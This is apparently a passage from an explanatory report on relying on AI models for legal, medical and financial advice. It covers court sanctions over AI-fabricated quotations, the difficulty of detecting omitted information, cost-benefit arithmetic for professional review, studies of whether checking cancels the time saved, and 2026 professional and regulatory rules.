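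*United States v. Farris* (2026), decided the same month by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerns errors that are harder to catch than invented cases. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug offences and was appealing against an increase in his sentencing range for playing a leading role. His lawyer had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher behind Westlaw, to produce a first draft. The lawyer then spent six hours adding to it. The court found that every problematic citation referred to a real authority, but three quotations did not appear in the sources cited, and the briefs misrepresented what two earlier cases had decided.

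| Error | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|
| A case that does not exist (Sullivan & Cromwell) | Search for the case |
| An invented quotation from a real source (*Farris*) | Search the text of the source |
| A claim that the court in *Washington* reversed an increase like Farris's, when it had upheld one (*Farris*) | Read the outcome |
| Reliance on *Anthony*, where the court did set aside an increase, but for an irrelevant reason (*Farris*) | Read the court's reasoning and compare the facts |

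The brief's use of *Anthony* comes closest to an incomplete justification. The brief correctly said that the court had set aside an increase, but it also included an invented quotation saying there was no evidence that the defendant had directed others. He had conceded that he did. The court set aside the increase because of a question about how to count the people involved, which had nothing to do with Farris's appeal. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed and how it ended would have found nothing wrong.

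The Sixth Circuit held that citing real authorities did not excuse the lawyer. It refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

The same court had dealt with a similar problem a few weeks earlier in *Whiting v. City of Athens*. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that one brief cited a Supreme Court case for the rule that the First Amendment does not protect knowingly false statements of fact. The main opinion in the Supreme Court case had rejected the idea that false speech is generally unprotected.

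### Errors and good answers that nobody records

More cases like these are appearing in the public record. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, cited a database that listed 239 incidents of AI hallucination by US lawyers, not counting those by judges and people representing themselves. In April, *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) reported 1,333 entries in a database of similar incidents, up from about 90 a year earlier, and noted that many involved people without lawyers.

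The increase could come from wider use of AI, more careless use, or judges and opponents who now know what to look for. The number of recorded cases cannot give an error rate, because nobody counts the filings in which a model helped and made no mistake. A database of hallucinations is also biased toward errors that someone can prove. In *Farris*, the judges first became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results", and then found the false quotations during their review.

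Omissions are much less likely to reach such a record. A court filing has an opponent with a reason to look for mistakes, but advice to a private individual usually doesn't. If the employee with ten unapproved trips accepts the answer of $0 and drops the claim, they don't know anything went wrong, and the Company has no reason to mention it. If a model explains both readings and the employee recovers $4,000, nobody records that either.

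A better estimate would require a random sample of ordinary conversations, used with consent. Professionals would need to check them for missing legal interpretations, diagnoses and financial figures as well as false statements. They would also need to find out what each user did next, because Bean and colleagues found that users' final answers often left out even correct suggestions from the model.

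## When could a model advise on law, health or money without a professional?

A standalone adviser is a model whose advice a person acts on without review by a qualified professional. Whether using one is sensible depends partly on what the professional would have added. A lawyer advising the employee with ten unapproved trips would ask what each trip cost and whether the trips were booked as a package. The lawyer would also explain that "approved in advance" might cover only meals, and say which reading a court would probably accept. If the lawyer carelessly overlooked clause 5, the employee might recover the lost $4,000 from the lawyer or an insurer.

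A model cannot take responsibility for the result of its advice. It can ask for missing facts and state the alternative, though many models in the medical and contract tests often failed to do so.

### People with no professional to ask

Without a model, many people would realistically get no advice. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a finding that low-income Americans get insufficient help with 92% of their civil legal problems.

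Debt collection cases in Los Angeles show what can happen when people go without legal help. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases brought by companies that buy unpaid debts. In every case, the court had ruled for the company by default because the defendant hadn't responded. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond. In 4% of the audited cases, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded the company less.

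The court's attorneys had checked these cases, but they spend only about four minutes on each one. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, 6 had a major defect, but the court rejected none on the grounds the researchers audited.

A model could probably help such a defendant a good deal, since even imperfect advice may be much better than losing by default. The time limit for these claims is four years from the last payment, so the model would need to ask for that date and explain that the defendant must respond to the claim to raise the time limit as a defense.

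Bean and colleagues found that people making medical decisions did not always do better with a model than without one. Law lacks equivalent evidence, and Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of legal writing by AI. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit users' accounts of using AI for legal advice. Most of those who acted on the advice did not report checking it, though some may have checked without mentioning it.

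### What a review is worth

Someone who can afford a professional still has to decide when to pay for one. Suppose a model's advice has a 2% chance of containing an error that would cost the user $50,000. The expected loss, or the average over many such decisions, is 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000. A professional who catches 60% of these errors saves the user $600 on average, so a $300 review is worth it.

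More generally, a review is worth its price when

chance of an error × cost of the error × share of errors caught > price of the review.

The numbers are invented, and the result changes easily:

| Change to the example | Average saving from review | Worth $300? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600 | Yes |
| The chance of an error is 10% | $3,000 | Yes |
| The user can recover 90% of the loss later | $60 | No |
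| The reviewer catches only 20% of errors | $200 | No |
| Only $4,000 is at stake, as in the travel claim | $48 | No |

For the travel claim, a $300 review is justified only if the chance of an error exceeds 12.5%. The chance may well be higher than that, because the contract is ambiguous and one reading has an obvious appeal. But it is cheaper for the employee to submit the claim and see whether the Company pays. If the Company refuses, the employee has lost little and can still see a lawyer. Dropping the claim is harder to undo, especially if a deadline passes.

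Reversibility helps only if the user notices the error, so an omission the user never discovers is irreversible in practice. If a user could recover 90% of a $50,000 loss but would notice the error only one time in three, the average recovery would fall to 30%, leaving an average loss of $35,000 per error. The review would then save $420 and be worth paying for again.

Omissions may also lower the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Williams argues that a reviewer can find a missing authority only by redoing the work, because nothing in the document points to it. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, also reports that omissions may be especially difficult to spot. But in one experiment cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. This is probably because experts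 know what a good note should contain, in which case an expert reviewer is much more useful than a careful layperson.

The assumed catch rate of 60% may be too high. If reviewers caught errors only as often as the radiologists in the Dratsch experiment overcame wrong suggestions, a very experienced reviewer would save about $455 in the $50,000 example and an inexperienced one $198. Only the very experienced reviewer would then be worth $300. Human review can do much better when errors are easy to see. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a cut of almost 90%.

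The calculation leaves out two reasons to pay for a review. A person who would be ruined by a $50,000 loss may reasonably pay more than the average saving to reduce that risk, as people do when they buy insurance. A client may also be able to recover money from a professional who was negligent. The reviewer in the example misses 40% of errors, which leaves an expected loss of $400. If a negligence claim would recover half of that on average, the review is worth another $200.

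The same method applies to someone choosing between a model and no advice. Suppose that, acting alone, this person has a 10% chance of making the $50,000 mistake, for an expected loss of $5,000. If a model cuts the chance to 2%, the expected loss falls by $4,000, and adding the $300 review saves only another $300 after its cost. On these numbers, most of the benefit comes from having any good advice at all. The model provides no such benefit if it doesn't improve the person's decision, as in much of the medical study.

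Williams points out that deciding sensibly whether to rely on legal AI requires knowing how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure. In practice, nobody knows the right numbers. Existing studies measure only how often particular tools fail, and their methods differ too much for the results to be compared. One study put the error rate of commercial legal research tools at 17–33%, but those tools are now old and many of the errors may have been harmless.

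Even rough numbers are enough to rule out some uses. A customer can reasonably rely on a model alone to choose an easy-access savings account, because they can move the money later. It would be unwise to rely on one alone when deciding whether to give up a guaranteed pension or send home a child with signs of appendicitis. In an emergency, nobody should delay getting help to estimate the risks or consult a chatbot.

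### Cheaper ways to find what is missing

A user or firm can try several remedies before paying for a full review:

| Remedy | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for each reading and its consequences | A longer prompt | Indirect and mixed |
| Use a second model as a critic | Low | Good for false statements, weak for omissions |
| Have a solver list the necessary assumptions | Translation into formulas, plus a short question for a lawyer | None for this step |
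| Pay for human review | Often hundreds of dollars | Controlled experiments, with varied results |

The employee could ask the model to list every plausible meaning of clause 4, calculate what the Company owes under each, and name the fact or rule that would decide between them. The evidence that prompts can help comes mainly from medicine, where a safety prompt reduced unjustified answers to exam questions. But in contract tests, a structured prompt that told models to state their background assumptions made their answers less accurate.

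A model may also invent an alternative reading because the user asked for one. In *Hallucinated scepticism*, Guttenbeil (2026) describes asking AI to attack strong legal documents and says it almost always made up weak points. This is one lawyer's experience, but it is a good reason to ask the model which words support each reading. The employee can then check that clause 5 exists and mentions $500.

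**Using a second model.** Fox and colleagues tested whether models that review AI-written clinical notes can detect missing information. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one flawed one. The flawed note left out a fact from the consultation in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202. They scored the notes with eight reviewing methods and measured how often each method gave the flawed note a lower score, with 0.5 being no better than chance.

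The methods scored 0.79–0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50–0.63 on omissions. Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among reviewers did not make detection good enough to use.

A different procedure helped, in which the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. Fox and colleagues suggest that a list gives the model specific things to look for, which the question "is anything missing?" does not. The cheaper of two versions detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. The other detected 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%.

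These rates would produce many false alarms where serious omissions are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 answers contain one. The cheaper version would find about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 61 complete answers, so roughly 90% of its warnings would be false. If 300 of the 1,000 answers contained a serious omission, about 28% of the warnings would be false.

The employee could use the procedure by asking the model to list every clause that might affect payment and explain what each one does to the result. The list would include clause 5. It would not include clauses from a document the employee never uploaded, and it might miss a second meaning of clause 4, because an alternative reading is not a separate fact in the text.

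Combining different kinds of check can work better than using one. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested several checks on AI agents' runs of clinical tasks with planted faults. A majority vote of model judges caught 87% of the faults and a rule-based checker caught 71%, but together they caught 97%. The benchmark's own grader caught 91%, yet it accepted all 38 runs in which the researchers had removed a necessary laboratory check. Among 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted, the rule-based checker flagged 9 in which the agent correctly ordered nothing but had never looked up the result that justified this decision.

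Disagreement between models can also help identify which answers a professional should check. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. They found errors in 3 of the 11 claims that a second model had disputed (27.3%) and 2 of the other 89 (2.2%). These counts are small, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Agreement is less informative, since all six models in the contract-prediction study got the same five contracts wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly argues that having both a doctor and a model review cases improves safety only if the two do not fail on the same ones.

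**Listing the necessary assumptions.** Wang and Gilpin proposed in May 2026 that a program should tell a lawyer exactly which extra premises a conclusion needs:

1. A model translates the contract and the facts into formulas.
2. A solver checks whether the conclusion follows from them.
3. If it does not, the system finds the smallest set of added premises that would make it follow.
4. A lawyer decides whether contract law or the context supplies each premise.

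In the reimbursement example, the $0 answer depends on the premise that "approved in advance" applies to travel. The $4,000 answer depends on the premises that the phrase applies only to meals and that each trip is a separate travel cost. A lawyer could probably assess these premises much faster than a whole contract. If that cut the price of a review from $300 to $50, a review would be worth buying for the $4,000 claim whenever the chance of an error exceeded about 2%, instead of 12.5%.

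Wang and Gilpin suggest that a few simple assumptions are a sign that an automated answer deserves confidence, while many or complex ones are a sign of real difficulty. The example gives reason to doubt this, because the $0 answer needs fewer assumptions, but the dispute is entirely about the one assumption it makes.

The proposal also does not explain how to restrict which premises a program may add. A useful system would need such a restriction, because a program can always make a conclusion follow by adding the conclusion itself as a premise, such as "the Company owes nothing". Wang and Gilpin report no test of this step. The step would also do little for a person without a lawyer, who may not know whether contract law supplies a premise.

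Developers could also reduce the problem at its source by scoring models in a way that rewards expressing uncertainty, but users cannot make that change.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

If a professional has to check everything a model writes, using the model may not make advice any cheaper. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that efficiency gains from AI in legal practice are met by a corresponding increase in the need to check its output, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Yuvaraj says the extra checking is needed because models have no reliable connection to reality and do not show how they reached an answer, while lawyers owe strict duties of honesty to courts and clients. In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis and says lawyers must exhaustively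 verify whatever a model produces.

Suppose a lawyer takes five hours to write a memo. If a model drafts it in minutes but the lawyer needs five hours to check the draft, the lawyer saves no time. If checking takes two hours, the lawyer saves about three. The paradox therefore depends on whether checking takes as long as doing the work.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's critique, objects that lawyers already check junior colleagues' work and that Yuvaraj provides no data about time. A reader replied that it can take a long time to establish that an invented case does not exist, and that lawyers also have to look for what a model left out.

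Worledge and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly. They trained 66 law students to review debt cases against seven legal requirements, then gave some of them recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1. The assistant found relevant passages in the court filings, then used them to write its recommendation, with links so students could check the originals. Students with the assistant took 25.9% less time per requirement, including the time spent checking, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points.

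The assistant sped students up most when they would otherwise have searched many pages for a fact. Students with the assistant were 34% faster at finding the date of the last payment. They were 18% faster at tracing who had owned the debt, which requires more reasoning, but this difference was not statistically significant. A quotation is usually quicker to check than to find, but someone checking an argument may have to work through it again.

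Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students. AI highlighting of a legal complaint cut the students' time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither time nor quality. Highlighting directs readers to the source, so they don't have to find out what a summary left out.

The debt study is less encouraging about the accuracy gained from human review. Averaged across the seven requirements, the error rate was 11.6% for unaided students, 7.3% for the assistant alone and 6.3% for students using the assistant. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they must also have rejected some correct recommendations, because their error rate was only about one-seventh lower than the assistant's, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the $50,000 example, removing one-seventh of errors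 would save about $140, less than the price of the review. An experienced lawyer might do better than students new to the task.

Other trials with law students also found gains. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, randomly assigned students to use o1-preview, Vincent AI (a legal research tool) or no AI. The tools raised productivity by 50–130% in five of six tasks. They also improved the quality of the work. In a later trial with about 100 students, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, those who used AI to synthesise legal sources were faster and produced work that was 50–70% better. But when students used AI to revise their memos, some of the strongest drafts got worse.

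These students did not risk a court sanction or a negligence claim, so they may have checked less than a practising lawyer would. Doctors who are responsible for a patient seem to save less time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 reports drafted by a small model. They changed about 8% of the content, but on average did not rate this as faster than writing the reports themselves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that professional responsibility requires a complete check however accurate the draft is.

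That pilot was tiny and relied on the physicians' ratings of time saved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Objectively measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

The evidence does not support the paradox as a general rule. Checking can take less time than doing the work when the task has a fixed list of requirements and the model links each claim to its source. The paradox is more convincing when the reviewer has to look for an authority, diagnosis or reading that the model never mentioned.

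### What the rules require in late 2026

Professional rules for US lawyers are less strict than Yuvaraj's standard of exhaustive checking. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, advises lawyers to understand a tool's capabilities and limitations. How much they should check depends on the tool and the task, and they may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Williams objects that most of the evidence needed to apply this standard does not exist.

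New York adopted a further policy on AI in court filings, Part 161, which took effect on 1 June 2026. It permits the use of AI and includes a model rule that judges may adopt. If a judge adopts the rule, anyone who files an AI-assisted document, including people representing themselves, must review it carefully and make sure it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The court may punish violations.

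The focus on fabrication does not cover omissions, because a brief can ignore the controlling case and still contain nothing fictitious. A lawyer's general duty of competence still applies to such an omission, but a person without a lawyer may not know the case exists. English law takes a similar approach to verification. According to *Responsible Legal Augmentation*, the High Court held in *Ayinde* (2025) that AI may assist lawyers only if they independently verify its output.

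US law exempts some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that exempt software must let a health professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

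This condition makes the justification a safeguard. It works well if a doctor can see that a recommendation rests on a wrong fact, but less well if the recommendation leaves out a second diagnosis. Patients are less able to review the basis of a recommendation, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that software intended for patients or caregivers can still be a regulated device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also makes the manufacturer's intended purpose central to whether software counts as a medical device.

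Financial rules similarly depend on who provides the advice and what the product is for. So in the UK, general-purpose chatbots fall outside the FCA's regulation, but purpose-built advice tools probably fall within it. In the US, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 generally covers people and firms whose business is giving paid advice about securities.

Model makers set their own conditions too. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from building or offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also bar automating high-stakes legal, medical or financial actions without human review. A company could break the terms by selling an automated legal adviser with no lawyer involved, but the employee does not seem to break them by asking ChatGPT about their own contract.

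Earlier terms were less clear on this point. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes a version that banned using the service for the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional. Some users might have thought this covered their own questions. The article describes such disclaimers as one way that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic shift liability to users. An employee who drops a $4,000 claim because a model advised it would therefore probably find it much harder to recover the money from the model's maker than from a careless lawyer.
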